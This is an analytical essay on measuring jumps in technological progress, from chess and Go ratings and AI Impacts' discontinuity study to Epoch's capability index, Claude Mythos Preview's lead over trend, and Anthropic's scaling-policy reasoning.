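The public saw only Crazy Stone and then AlphaGo, but DeepMind's staff saw every version in between, so progress may have looked gradual to them. Suppose a laboratory starts at Crazy Stone's level and improves its program by 100 Elo points every month for a year. Measured against the old rate of 230 points a year, each month's version is a jump of about 0.35 years, too small to notice. If the laboratory publishes only the last version, outsiders see the same improvement as a gain of 1,200 points in one year, a jump of 4.2 years.

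Silver and colleagues' tests suggest how AlphaGo's strength could divide into smaller steps. Running on one machine with neither of its main networks, the program had a rating of 1,457. Adding the policy network raised this to 2,416, adding the value network raised it to 2,890, and running the program on many computers raised it to 3,140. Even the largest of these steps is only about four years of progress. But the steps are not a history of the project, because the researchers made the weaker versions by removing parts from the finished program. Their paper gives no dated ratings from the months of development, so we can't tell from it how smooth the actual progress was.

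Whether to use the public or the private record depends on the question. The public record is the right one for a company or government that depends on published results, because it can be surprised by several years of progress at once, however steadily the laboratory worked. An analyst who wants to know whether a single idea can suddenly transform a program needs the private record, which consists of the laboratory's own dated versions.

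DeepMind's later announcements show how much the size of a jump depends on how often a developer publishes. Grace notes that the version of AlphaGo that beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, in May 2017 lost 89 of 100 games to a new version that DeepMind revealed that October. That result corresponds to a gain of about 360 Elo points, or just over a year of progress at the old rate. If DeepMind had published nothing between 2015 and October 2017, this gain would have been part of one much larger jump.

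## Judging whether a jump is real and how unusual it is

AlphaGo and the leading chess program of 2008 each represented a jump of about four years of earlier progress, but the chess jump was much more unusual for its game. Computer Go had jumped before. For example, the Ing Challenge handicap fell by four stones in one year, a jump of about three years. Some of that unevenness came from the contest's rules, which Grace notes recorded progress only in steps of two stones. Chess programs had improved more steadily, and no earlier jump in their ratings had reached a year and a half.

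The size of a jump in years measures how far a record beat the trend, but not how often records beat it by that much. Someone deciding whether to be surprised needs to know both. It also helps to check first that the jump came from better technology and not from a change in the test.

### The chess jump of 2008

The Swedish Chess Computer Association rated chess programs by having them play thousands of games against each other at tournament speed. Its top rating rose from 1,631 at the end of 1984 to 3,502 at the end of 2018. AI Impacts examined the top rating at the end of each year in that period and found no jump equal to ten years of earlier progress.

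The largest jump came in 2008, when the program Deep Rybka 3 reached a rating of 3,238, which was 303 points above the 2007 leader. The top rating had risen by 56.7 points a year since 1984, so the gain equals 5.3 years of progress. Subtracting the year that passed leaves a jump of 4.3 years. (AI Impacts' earlier figure of a bit over five years seems to omit this subtraction.) The next largest jump, in 1999, was 1.3 years. AI Impacts reported the 2008 jump, although it was well below the ten-year threshold, because it stood out in such a regular series.

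Part of the gain came from new computers. The association had faced criticism for testing on outdated machines, according to ChessBase's *rybka fritz lead on the computer rating lists*, and it replaced them in 2008. Grace reports that the new machines had twice the processor speed and four times as many cores, and that the change raised the average program's rating by 120 points.

The association also tested Deep Rybka 3 on the old hardware, where it was rated 3,066, according to ChessBase. So 131 points of the 303-point gain came from the better program and 172 from the better computer. Every year-end leader from 2001 to 2007 ran on that old hardware, and the top rating rose by 37.7 points a year over that period. Compared with that trend, the better program was a jump of 2.5 years.

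Hardware had caused earlier steps too. In 1990, the program Mephisto Portorose gained 111 points over its 1989 rating by moving to a faster processor. The two largest yearly gains between 1991 and 2007 also came in years when the leading program ran on a new type of machine.

Two other rating lists support the view that the software jump was real. Both showed large jumps when Deep Rybka 3 appeared, and Grace points out that neither had changed its hardware at the time. But ratings can also mislead. In 2012, all the top programs on one of these lists lost around 200 points at once, although the software of 2011 was still available and can't have become worse. Grace suspected a change in the rating method. At 56.7 points a year, 200 points is about 3.5 years of progress, so a change in method can shift ratings by nearly as much as the most notable jump in chess. The best protection against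 this is to run the old and new systems on the same test, as the association did with Deep Rybka 3.

### Surprise in standard deviations

An analyst can measure how unusual a jump is by comparing it with the normal variation in yearly progress. In the model that Farmer and Lafond tested on technology costs, each year's change is the earlier rate r plus a random shock. The standard deviation of the shocks, s, measures their typical size. To estimate s, the analyst subtracts r from each yearly change in the trend window, squares the results, adds them up, divides by the number of changes minus one and takes the square root.

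A record that is a jump of J years beats the forecast by J × r on the chosen scale. Dividing by s shows how many ordinary shocks that is. If the record comes one year after the last one,

surprise = J × r / s

where the surprise is in standard deviations.

Suppose the logarithm of one technology's performance rises by an average of 0.10 a year, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A jump of 3 years is then 3 × 0.10 / 0.05 = 6 standard deviations. In another technology, the logarithm rises by an average of 0.02 a year with a standard deviation of 0.10, so a jump of 10 years is 10 × 0.02 / 0.10 = 2 standard deviations. If the shocks follow a bell curve, a year at least 2 standard deviations above average happens about once in 44 years, and a year at least 6 standard deviations above average happens about once in a billion years. Yet only the ten-year jump would meet AI Impacts' threshold.

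Real technologies differ in the same way. The table uses Farmer and Lafond's estimates of r and s for the logarithm of cost. Here r is the yearly fall, so an r of 0.10 means that costs fall by roughly 10% a year.

| Technology | r | s | Surprise of a 3-year jump | Surprise of a 10-year jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.50 | 0.24 | 6.3 | 20.8 |
| Acrylic fibre | 0.10 | 0.06 | 5.0 | 16.7 |
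| DNA sequencing | 0.84 | 0.83 | 3.0 | 10.1 |
| Solar modules | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.0 | 6.7 |
| Primary aluminium | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.8 | 2.5 |

A three-year jump in the cost of acrylic fibre would be twice as surprising as a ten-year jump in the cost of aluminium.

Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies with faster progress had larger shocks. On average, s was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times r. They knew of no reason to expect this in advance, but suggested that investors may have to accept more risk to get faster progress, or that fast progress amplifies fluctuations. If costs fall by about 10% a year, this relationship makes one standard deviation roughly one year of progress, so a jump of four years is about four standard deviations. If costs fall by 2% a year, one standard deviation is nearly two years of progress.

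In chess, the yearly changes up to 2007 had a standard deviation of about 49 points. The 2008 jump was 4.3 years of progress at 56.7 points a year, or about 5 standard deviations. On the old hardware alone, the jump was 2.5 years of progress and the standard deviation was about 32 points, which makes the jump just under 3 standard deviations. The new software was still unusual, but 2008 looked extraordinary in large part because of the new computer.

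### What the formula assumes

The short formula works only for a record that comes a year after the last one. Over longer gaps the shocks accumulate, and any error in the earlier rate grows with each year of extrapolation. With E for the years since the last record and W for the number of yearly changes in the trend window, Farmer and Lafond's error formula leads to

surprise = J × r / (s × √(E + E²/W))

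If chess had gone ten years without a new record and then made the same jump of 4.3 years, the surprise would have been only about 1.3 standard deviations.

A short history makes the result much less reliable. Suppose a record beats the one-year forecast by 2.5 times s. If we knew r and s exactly, this would happen by chance in about 0.6% of years. If we had to estimate both from five yearly changes, the figure would be about 4%. AlexNet's two predecessors on ImageNet give only one yearly change, so we can't estimate s from them.

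The formula also treats each year's shock as independent, although fast years tended to follow fast years in Farmer and Lafond's data. This correlation has little effect on forecasts one year ahead, but it makes errors over several years up to about 1.4 times as large as the formula implies.

The bell curve is a further assumption. Farmer and Lafond found little evidence that extreme errors were more common than it predicts, but they studied yearly costs, mostly of chemicals, energy and electronics. Series of records, by contrast, never fall and often have long gaps. They also include nuclear weapons, which no bell curve fitted to chemical explosives could have predicted. It would therefore be a mistake to convert 5 standard deviations in chess into odds of one in several million. A result that large mainly suggests that something outside the model happened, such as a new method, a new test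 or an error in the data.

Anyone who searches a long history for jumps should also expect to find some by chance. In the invented technology with r = 0.02 and s = 0.10, a ten-year jump has a 2.3% chance of happening in any given year, but the chance of at least one in forty years is 60%.

A more basic problem is that the invented technology would need about forty years of data to show statistically significant improvement at the 10% level. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 that failed this test. The test is worth applying before converting any gain into years, because the conversion divides the gain by the rate of improvement, and that rate might be zero.

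### AI Impacts' "robust" label

AI Impacts relied on Grace's judgment of which discontinuities were robust and did not calculate noise. Grace judged 14 of the 39 large discontinuities and 6 of the 49 moderate ones to be robust, only 20 of the 88 in total.

The Great Suspension Bridge of 1834 was a jump of 403 years in the length of the longest bridge span, and the George Washington Bridge of 1931 was a jump of 132 years. Only the second, smaller jump counts as robust, because it can be compared with fifteen earlier records instead of six and it almost doubled the longest span.

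A recent jump can also make the next one hard to judge. In 1918 the Paris Gun, a German artillery piece, fired shells about 42 kilometres high, a robust jump of 227 years in the altitude reached by human-made objects. The V-2 rocket doubled that height in 1942, a jump of 120 years, but this jump does not count as robust because the trend after the Paris Gun was unclear.

AI Impacts had figures for book production in Western Europe only every fifty or a hundred years. The printing press coincides with a jump of 180 years, but the same series has jumps of 162 years around 900 and 135 years around 1200. Being a century ahead of the trend is not remarkable in data this widely spaced.

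These decisions seem sensible, but another researcher could have made some of them differently. Grace made them knowing which famous invention each point represented and how large the jump was. The standard for "robust" also varied. The first intercontinental missile met it without a clear earlier trend because it was far above any plausible one, and the Pyramid of Djoser met it with only three earlier structures for comparison. A "robust" jump can therefore be one with a clear earlier trend or one so large that the exact trend hardly mattered.

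The statistical measure is easier to reproduce, but it needs fairly regular data, which most old technologies lack. An analyst should calculate the standard deviation for a yearly series like the chess ratings. When there are only a handful of records scattered over centuries, a stated judgment is probably the best available, and a second judge would make it more convincing.

### How often jumps happened

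AI Impacts examined 38 trends in 21 areas of technology.

| | All discontinuities | Large and robust |
|---|---|---|
| Number found | 88 | 14 |
| Events that caused them | 63 | 10 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 (53%) | 12 (32%) |

There are fewer events than discontinuities because one event can break several records. The Pyramid of Djoser appears in three lists of structure heights, the *Great Eastern* in two measures of ship size, and the 1919 flight in the speeds of both passengers and weapons, so the 38 trends are not independent tests. Of the 21 areas, 9 (43%) had a large robust discontinuity.

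Before finishing its investigation, AI Impacts considered jumps of more than ten years rare and had verified about five. Grace later wrote that they were more common than she had thought, partly because a systematic calculation finds many jumps that nobody would notice on a graph.

AI Impacts gives two yearly rates of discontinuities, which differ mainly in how they weight long histories. The average trend had large robust discontinuities at 0.1% a year, while the rate of discontinuities across all years of all metrics was about 0.02%. Suppose one trend has one jump in 100 years and another has none in 9,900 years. The average of their rates is 0.5% a year, but the pooled rate is one jump in 10,000 years, or 0.01% a year. AI Impacts' altitude series alone starts in 350,000 BC, so most of the years in the pooled figure are prehistoric. The average across trends is more useful for thinking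 about a modern technology, and it comes to a chance of about 1% per decade.

In the average trend, large robust discontinuities made up 1.4% of new records but 14% of total progress. In trends that had at least one, they accounted for 38% of the progress.

### Why the rates are probably too high

AI Impacts collected around ninety suggestions of possible jumps through questions on Facebook and Quora, conversations, a public offer of rewards, and an image search for graphs with abrupt changes. Discover reported that the rewards were $50 to $500 for strong historical examples. The researchers then kept the cases for which they could find data. They had not finished with around fifty of the suggestions.

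This kind of selection can make rare events look common. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 metrics contain a large jump. If people suggest half of those 50 and one in twenty of the other 950, the list will contain 25 metrics with a jump and about 48 without. A researcher who studied the whole list would find jumps in about a third of the metrics, close to AI Impacts' 32%, although the true rate was 5%. The numbers are invented, but similar selection could produce the 32% even if large jumps were much rarer in technology generally.

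For this reason, AI Impacts calls its results a loose upper bound on the frequency of discontinuities in similar trends. The results could also be too low, because the researchers studied some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps outside those years. They wanted to find out how easy large jumps are to find and in what circumstances they happen, which does not require a random sample.

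### Fifty technologies from a list

Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this selection by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors were presumably not thinking about jumps. Sempere read briefly about each and judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not. Twelve of the discontinuities, or 24% of the sample, were "big". With only 50 technologies, the true share could be roughly 14% to 37% from sampling error alone.

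The sample is more representative than AI Impacts' cases, but the judgments are less exact. Sempere did not require data or a calculation in years, and warned that someone interested in discontinuities may see too many of them. Another commenter objected to counting cases such as the rise in petroleum use, because the use of a better technology can shoot up as it replaces a worse one, even if people's ability to heat their homes improves gradually.

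Sempere's 24% can't be compared directly with AI Impacts' 32%. To relate the two figures, Sempere assumed that a third of the twelve big discontinuities would prove large and robust if someone investigated them properly. That gives 4 of 50 technologies, or 8%.

A researcher from AI Impacts' project replied that the two studies covered different stages of one process. The project had started with suggestions, dropped the weak ones after a quick look, collected data on the rest and then calculated the jumps. Its 32% is the share of strong candidates that passed the final stages, whereas Sempere estimated the share of all technologies that would be strong candidates. On this view, multiplying the two shares is correct.

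The researcher then checked the eight technologies that both Sempere and the project had studied. Sempere had marked seven as plausible big discontinuities, and the project had found large robust ones in three of those seven, or 43%. This suggested that a third might be too low. However, some of Sempere's entries were broad fields such as robotics, which contain so many technologies that they will probably include a jump somewhere, even if jumps are rare in each one.

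Sempere answered that eight cases were too few to distinguish a rate of a third from one of 43%. If the true rate were 32%, there would be a 28% chance of finding exactly two among eight and a 27% chance of finding exactly three. Sempere also divided the 50 technologies into broad and narrow ones and found big discontinuities in 24% of each group. That counts against breadth as an explanation for the result, although the groups were small and Sempere again relied on personal judgment to divide them.

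Sempere estimated about a 10% chance that a technology ever has a large robust discontinuity, and about a 1% chance per year for technologies that do have one at some point. The yearly figure comes from eleven technologies, whose first big discontinuity came on average 88 years after 1750 or after the technology began, whichever was later. Together these estimates imply a 0.1% chance per year for a technology picked at random. AI Impacts' rate is also 0.1%, but this is weak confirmation because Sempere's 10% is partly based on AI Impacts' 32%.

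For AI, Sempere raised the estimates to 30% and 2% a year without claiming a principled method. One reason was that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, might have been a discontinuity. Commenters disagreed. GPT-3 had ten times as many parameters as the largest language model of a few months earlier, but its ability to predict text seemed to follow a known relationship with model size, so it could have been a jump in size but not in performance.

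### Which metrics jump most

AI Impacts sorted its metrics by what they measure. A feature, such as a ship's size, is a desirable quality that is not the main purpose of the work. A performance metric, such as the amount of cotton one worker can clean in a day, comes close to measuring that purpose. Technical metrics concern basic physical quantities, and product metrics concern things people use.

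| Kind of metric | Trends | Discontinuities | Discontinuities per trend | Trends with a large discontinuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product features | 16 | 73 | 4.6 | 11 |
| Technical features | 8 | 8 | 1.0 | 3 |
| Product performance | 6 | 2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Other | 8 | 5 | 0.6 | 1 |

Product features may jump more than overall performance because a builder can improve one feature by sacrificing others. The Paris Gun fired shells to a great height, but it carried a small payload, wore out its barrels quickly and could hit only targets the size of a city. Overall performance is harder to improve this way because the sacrifices lower it. By the same reasoning, a score on one narrow AI test should jump more easily than a measure of general ability, but AI Impacts' two AI trends are too few to check this.

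The difference between the groups may also be smaller than it looks. Structure heights and ship sizes account for 46 of the 88 discontinuities, often because related lists count the same event more than once. The Empire State Building appears four times. Choosing fewer lists of tall buildings would have weakened the pattern.

Trends with unclear shapes also had more jumps. Ten trends looked linear at some dates and exponential at others, and all ten had discontinuities. Among the twenty that kept a consistent shape, discontinuities were about half as common. We should expect this if some discontinuities appear only because the wrong trend was chosen.

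### Jumps and changes of pace

Discontinuities coincided with sharp changes of pace in 14 of the 15 trends that had such changes. Only 20 of all 38 trends had a discontinuity, so at most 6 of the other 23 did. The difference between 93% and at most 26% is too large to dismiss easily, even in a small collection.

Some of the overlap comes from the method, because AI Impacts' third-record rule and sparse data can each make a lasting change of pace show up as discontinuities. Such a discontinuity is the start of that change, so it gives no independent warning of it.

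A better test is whether progress stayed fast after the jump. The record for light intensity had been growing by about half a percent a year before the argon flashes of 1943, and it grew by an average of 90% a year over the next 65 years, mainly because of lasers. Book production in Western Europe had been doubling every 104 years, and it began to double every 43 years shortly after the printing press appeared.

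In chess, by contrast, progress slowed after the jump. The record Deep Rybka 3 set on the Swedish association's list in 2008 stood until 2013, when the program Komodo beat it by three points. Komodo's rating of 3,241 was slightly below the trend from before 2008, which would have reached about 3,275 by then. Deep Rybka 3 therefore did not mark the start of faster progress, at least over those five years.

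## Measuring jumps in months on a combined capability index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the closest equivalent for language models to the Swedish chess list, which rated programs on one scale for decades from their games against one another. The ECI is a single score for general capability that the research organisation Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks. The best model scored about 126 in March 2023, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the record as of November 2026 at 174. The recent trend is 14 points a year, so a ten-year jump would take a gain of at least 140 points, nearly three times the rise in the best score over that whole period. Jumps on this index amount to months of earlier progress, which makes them too small for AI Impacts' ten-year threshold to distinguish between them.

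### One scale for models and benchmarks

A single benchmark can't track progress over a long period because the best models soon score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. This is called saturation, and Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* says it tends to happen within one to three years.

The ECI gets round this by linking benchmarks through the models that took more than one of them. If one model took an easy test and a medium one, and another model took the medium test and a hard one, their results on the shared test connect all three. The technique, item response theory, comes from education, where students sit different exams and examiners still want to compare them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

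expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, or its ECI, and D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope a sets how quickly scores rise around that point. A computer looks for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known results together.

This is the Elo formula with a benchmark in place of the opponent, except that each benchmark has its own slope. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, both have a difficulty of 145.4. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI, where the slope is 0.21, and about 35 on WeirdML, where it is 0.08.

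The formula also shows how saturation shrinks the differences between models' scores. On ARC-AGI, a model at 145 should score 48% and a model at 150 should score 72%. Models at 169 and 174 should score 99.3% and 99.8%. Both pairs are five points apart in capability, but the second pair's scores differ by only half a percentage point, which a single mislabelled question could hide.

Faulty questions can also distort the number of months. *How good is Mythos?*, an independent analysis from May 2026, gives an example from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems. OpenAI checked 138 of them and found serious faults in 59.4%, so a model should not fairly score much above 83.6%. Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, which put it ten months ahead of the benchmark's own trend, largely because scores had hardly moved for nearly a year. On SWE-bench Pro, which has different problems and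 fewer known faults, it was about three months ahead.

### What equal differences assume

Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. In the formula, each extra point adds the same amount to the log-odds of success on a given benchmark. As with Elo ratings, equal gains may still take different amounts of effort.

The index also treats capability as one quantity. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a general score of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. On software engineering alone, GPT-6 Astra scored 164 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. A different mix of benchmarks could have given Anthropic the record instead.

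The index has some outside support from the time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in working time for a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of five points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* found an almost perfectly straight relationship between Anthropic's version of the index and the logarithm of the time horizon. This means that a gain of a given number of points matched about the same percentage increase in time horizon for weak and strong models in the comparison. The two measures could still share a distortion, since both rely heavily on programming.

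The index's scale is arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, and choosing other anchors would only change the units. In the first release of its own index, Anthropic accidentally set the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130. This stretched all the gaps between models by the same factor but didn't change how many months ahead of trend any model was.

### Scores that change afterwards

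A model's ECI can change when other models take more tests. Epoch fits all the scores together, so new results can shift the estimated difficulty of a benchmark and, with it, the ECI of every model that took it.

A model's score can change between editions of the index. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 166 in Lee's article to 169 in November, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Claude Fable 5.1's rose from 164 to 166 by October, when Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave it the same score as Google's Gemini 4 Argon. New test results and refitting could both have contributed. At 14 points a year, Astra's three-point rise equals about two and a half months of progress, as much as many of the jumps people want to measure. An analyst should therefore take both the old record and the new one from the same edition.

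The method also changed, on 4 November 2026 according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Emilia Álvarez and Barry (2026) replaced a search for the single best-fitting set of values with a Bayesian calculation of how plausible each possible value is. This makes it possible to estimate the probability that one model is more capable than another. Bogaart and colleagues give Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being more capable than Fable 5.1. The new method moved scores for models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average, or 26 days of progress at the current rate.

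Under the new calculation, a perfect score would lie infinitely far up the scale, so Epoch enters 100% as 99.9%. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objected that this choice affects the results. Judging by the formula, a perfect score on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, taken alone, would place a model 11 points higher if Epoch entered it as 99.99% instead. A model's other results reduce the effect, but the strongest models, whose jumps attract attention, are also the most likely to have perfect scores.

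### Six months or fourteen

A model seven points above the trend line is 6 months ahead if the line rises 14 points a year, but 14 months ahead if it rises 6 points a year.

Epoch AI estimated both rates by fitting straight lines to record-setting models. The faster rate comes from the 13 reasoning models that set records between September 2024 and June 2026. These models work through a problem in writing before they answer. The slower rate comes from ten models without this ability, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The faster rate is the sensible choice for a model released in 2026, since models without this ability no longer set records. Using the slower rate would more than double every figure.

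Reasoning models brought both a jump in capability and a change in the rate of progress. When OpenAI released the first two on 12 September 2024, Epoch's trend line for reasoning models was 4.7 points above its line for other models, equal to about nine months of progress at the older rate.

AI Impacts' method gives a much larger estimate because it uses only the earlier records to set the rate of progress. The best score had risen from 126.2 for GPT-4 to 130.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, or 3 points a year. OpenAI's o1-mini then gained 6.6 points in twelve weeks. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken 2.2 years, so the jump was about two years. But the earlier rate is uncertain. Epoch's 90% interval for GPT-4 runs from 121 to 130, and if its true score was 124, the jump shrinks to 1.2 years. Nine months is probably the better estimate, though it depends on models released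 later and couldn't have been calculated at the time.

### Testing for acceleration

A bend that looks obvious on a graph may still be due to chance, so Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests for one by comparing how well different curves predict later results. It fits eight kinds of curve to the results up to a given date, uses each to predict the following months, then adds the next result and repeats this. It ranks the curves mainly by their prediction errors over six months.

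They did this for four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index based on WeirdML's second version. On the first three, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. Because several curves that bend upwards gradually also predicted well, the test is better evidence that progress sped up than that it sped up suddenly.

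WeirdML showed no acceleration, since a single straight line fitted its results best. One possible reason is that the benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies have not recently trained their models for those conditions. Another is that it has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which may be too little to detect a real change.

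The exception matters because the other three measures lean towards programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these subjects, so the subjects suit reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. If reinforcement learning explains the speed-up, 14 points a year is the pace of progress on work that computers can check, and a six-month lead on the ECI may not mean a six-month lead in other work, such as legal advice.

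### Claude Mythos Preview and the slope ratio

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and restricted it to selected partners because of its ability to attack software. In the model's system card, the technical report published with it, Anthropic introduced its own version of the ECI and reported that its progress had accelerated.

Anthropic's version of the index applies Epoch's approach to about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Only a few tests and models link the internal results to the public ones, so the scores don't match Epoch's. Anthropic then keeps only those of its own models that scored higher than all its earlier ones, fits a trend made of two straight lines, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. This method follows Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the research behind the index. Anthropic tried three of its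 earlier models as the point where the lines meet, and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3.

*Over eight months of progress in two*, the outside essay that measured the model's gain from its predecessor, gives the rates of progress before and after two of the breakpoints. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the rate rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With the break at Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4. The earlier rates are almost identical, but the later ones differ because the period after the break is 4.4 months in the first case and only two in the second, and one high score at the end tilts a short line much more than a long one.

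A slope ratio becomes a lead in months as follows:

lead = (slope ratio − 1) × length of the later piece

The slope ratio of 1.86 gives a lead of 3.8 months, and the ratio of 4.3 gives 6.6 months. The leads differ less than the ratios and are easier to interpret. If a company gets five months ahead of its trend and stays that far ahead, the slope ratio is 3.5 after two months and 1.5 after ten. A one-time jump therefore produces a large ratio soon after a release, so a large ratio at that point is weak evidence about the pace to come. Anthropic wrote that it did not know whether the trend would continue.

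The essay's headline comes from the higher ratio, since 4.3 times two months is about 8.6 months of progress at the old rate. Its author also read the scores off Anthropic's graph, at roughly 153 for Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos Preview. At the old rate of 15.7 points a year, that eight-point gain is about six months of progress. The two estimates differ because a slope of 67.4 points a year would add 11 points in two months, not eight. The fitted line probably does not pass through Opus 4.6's score. Subtracting the two months that passed reduces the estimates to 6.6 and about 4 months.

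Nine days after the announcement, Anthropic released Opus 4.7 with a corrected index in its system card. On that index, Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above a line rising 13.6 points a year, a lead of 5.1 months.

### Ahead of whom?

On Epoch's public scale, the lead was much smaller. *How good is Mythos?* estimated the model's ECI in three ways and got 160.4, 161 and 161.5, which put it between one and two months ahead of the trend across all companies. The uncertainty range for the lowest estimate runs from one month behind the trend to 3.7 months ahead.

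Much of the disagreement is about which earlier systems to compare a new model with. Anthropic compared Mythos Preview only with its own models, which were behind OpenAI's at the time, so part of the jump was Anthropic catching up. Opus 4.6 scored 155.0 on Epoch's index, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had reached 158.6 in March. If Mythos Preview was at 161, it was six points above Opus 4.6, a jump of about three months, but 2.4 points above GPT-5.4 Pro, a jump of about one month.

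The choice of benchmarks explains some of the rest. Most benchmarks in Anthropic's collection were too easy for Mythos Preview, which left wide error bars. Anthropic named benchmark selection as its greatest uncertainty.

The date is also debatable. The trend uses general release dates for other models, but Mythos Preview was available only to partners, so *How good is Mythos?* uses the announcement date instead. Each month between announcement and general release shortens the lead by a month, so a two-month wait would have eliminated the lead on the public index.

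In cybersecurity, the two outside analyses disagreed. *How good is Mythos?* pooled the tests available in May and found a lead of about three weeks for Mythos, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 slightly further ahead. In June, Epoch AI found a lead of seven months for Mythos (90% interval 3 to 13 months) and three months for GPT-5.5.

The tests had changed in between. In May, the strongest evidence against a jump was CyberGym, on which Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. Epoch considers that benchmark nearly saturated, partly because some of its problem descriptions are too vague. Epoch's index added ExploitBench and ExploitGym, newer and harder tests of turning a known weakness into a working attack, and these showed a clear gap. Some of the earlier comparisons had also used a weaker, unfinished version of the model. Epoch's figure is more convincing for exploiting known weaknesses.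 It is much weaker evidence about finding new ones, because Epoch had no unsaturated benchmark for that skill.

The cyber index can't show whether attack skills are improving faster than other skills. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the scaling makes every subject index rise at the same overall pace as the general one, so only one-time jumps and shifts between models are visible.

| Calculation for Mythos Preview | Months ahead |
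|---|---|
| Anthropic's slope ratio of 1.86, over 4.4 months | 3.8 |
| Anthropic's slope ratio of 4.3, over 2 months | 6.6 |
| Gain over Opus 4.6, read off Anthropic's graph | 4 |
| Anthropic's corrected index, measured from its own line | 5.1 |
| Epoch's general scale, all companies | 1 to 2 |
| Cyber tests available in May | 0.75 |
| Epoch's cyber index in June | 7 |

The first four rows compare Anthropic's progress with its own past, which is the comparison its safety policy requires. The fifth row is the relevant one for judging whether the field as a whole jumped.

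### How Anthropic's policy uses the trend

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out what the company will do as its models become more dangerous. One concern is a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. According to Anthropic, a model crosses the relevant threshold in version 3.1, which applied to Mythos Preview, if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers without costing much more, or if automated research leads to "dramatic acceleration of (e.g., doubling) the pace of AI progress." Anthropic explains the second condition roughly as fitting two years of progress into one.

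If the trend shows that overall progress has not accelerated, AI can't have accelerated it much. If progress has accelerated, Anthropic has to find out why, since more staff or computing power would also speed it up.

For Mythos Preview, the slope ratios ranged from just below two to more than four, so Anthropic could no longer use the trend to rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic still concluded that it had not, and gave four reasons why the bend in the trend did not reflect a doubling caused by AI.

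1. People involved in the work said in interviews that the advances behind the model came from human research, without significant help from the AI models of the time.
2. The bend reflects how Mythos Preview was made. Any help it gives with research would appear only in later models.
3. Technical staff estimated that it made them about four times as productive, but research also needs computing power for experiments. Anthropic calculated that overall progress would less than double, and that doubling it would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large.
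4. Early reports that the model had made major discoveries by itself shrank when Anthropic looked into them. Some turned out to be reliable execution of a person's plan.

The first reason is the most direct, but Anthropic admits that it is the evidence "we are least able to substantiate publicly", because the details are commercially sensitive research. It gave external reviewers more information. The second reason is correct, but if the trend shows a speed-up only in the next generation of models, the model that caused it will already have been at work for months before the trend gives a warning.

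According to Anthropic, the factor that mattered most to the decision, more than these arguments, was that staff used the model every day and it did not seem close to replacing them, especially the senior ones. This is a judgement by the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, and Anthropic was less confident in it than for any earlier model.

A company that doubled its pace for a year would end up twelve months ahead of its old trend. Mythos Preview was four to seven months ahead, and it got there in one step. Anthropic needed to see the next models to tell whether this was a single jump or the start of a doubling. Opus 4.7 was only one point above the old trend line, but it was not a new record and came too soon to have benefited much from Mythos Preview. On the public index, the next record by an Anthropic model was Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.5 on 9 June, compared with 162.0 on Epoch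 AI's trend for that day. The public frontier was back on trend two months after the announcement, which fits a jump better than a lasting change of pace.

### Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra

The trend line kept rising over the summer and had reached 164.5 by mid-August, but no model in Epoch's data had yet beaten Fable 5. GPT-6 Astra then reached 169 in the autumn, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 on 9 November.

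Epoch's trend, fitted to data from 1 September and extended to that day, gives about 168. Fable 5.2 scored six points above that, which put it five months ahead of the trend. The trend's 90% prediction interval ends at about 174, so under the old trend a score at least this high had roughly a one-in-twenty chance. Several companies release models every few weeks, so an occasional result like that is not very surprising.

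The jump is smaller when measured from the previous record. The five-point gain over Astra equals 4.3 months of progress. Astra is missing from Epoch's data of 1 September but shared the top place by 23 October, so it probably came about two to ten weeks before the new record. Subtracting that time leaves a jump of two to four months. Astra was already above the line, which accounts for the rest of the five-month lead.

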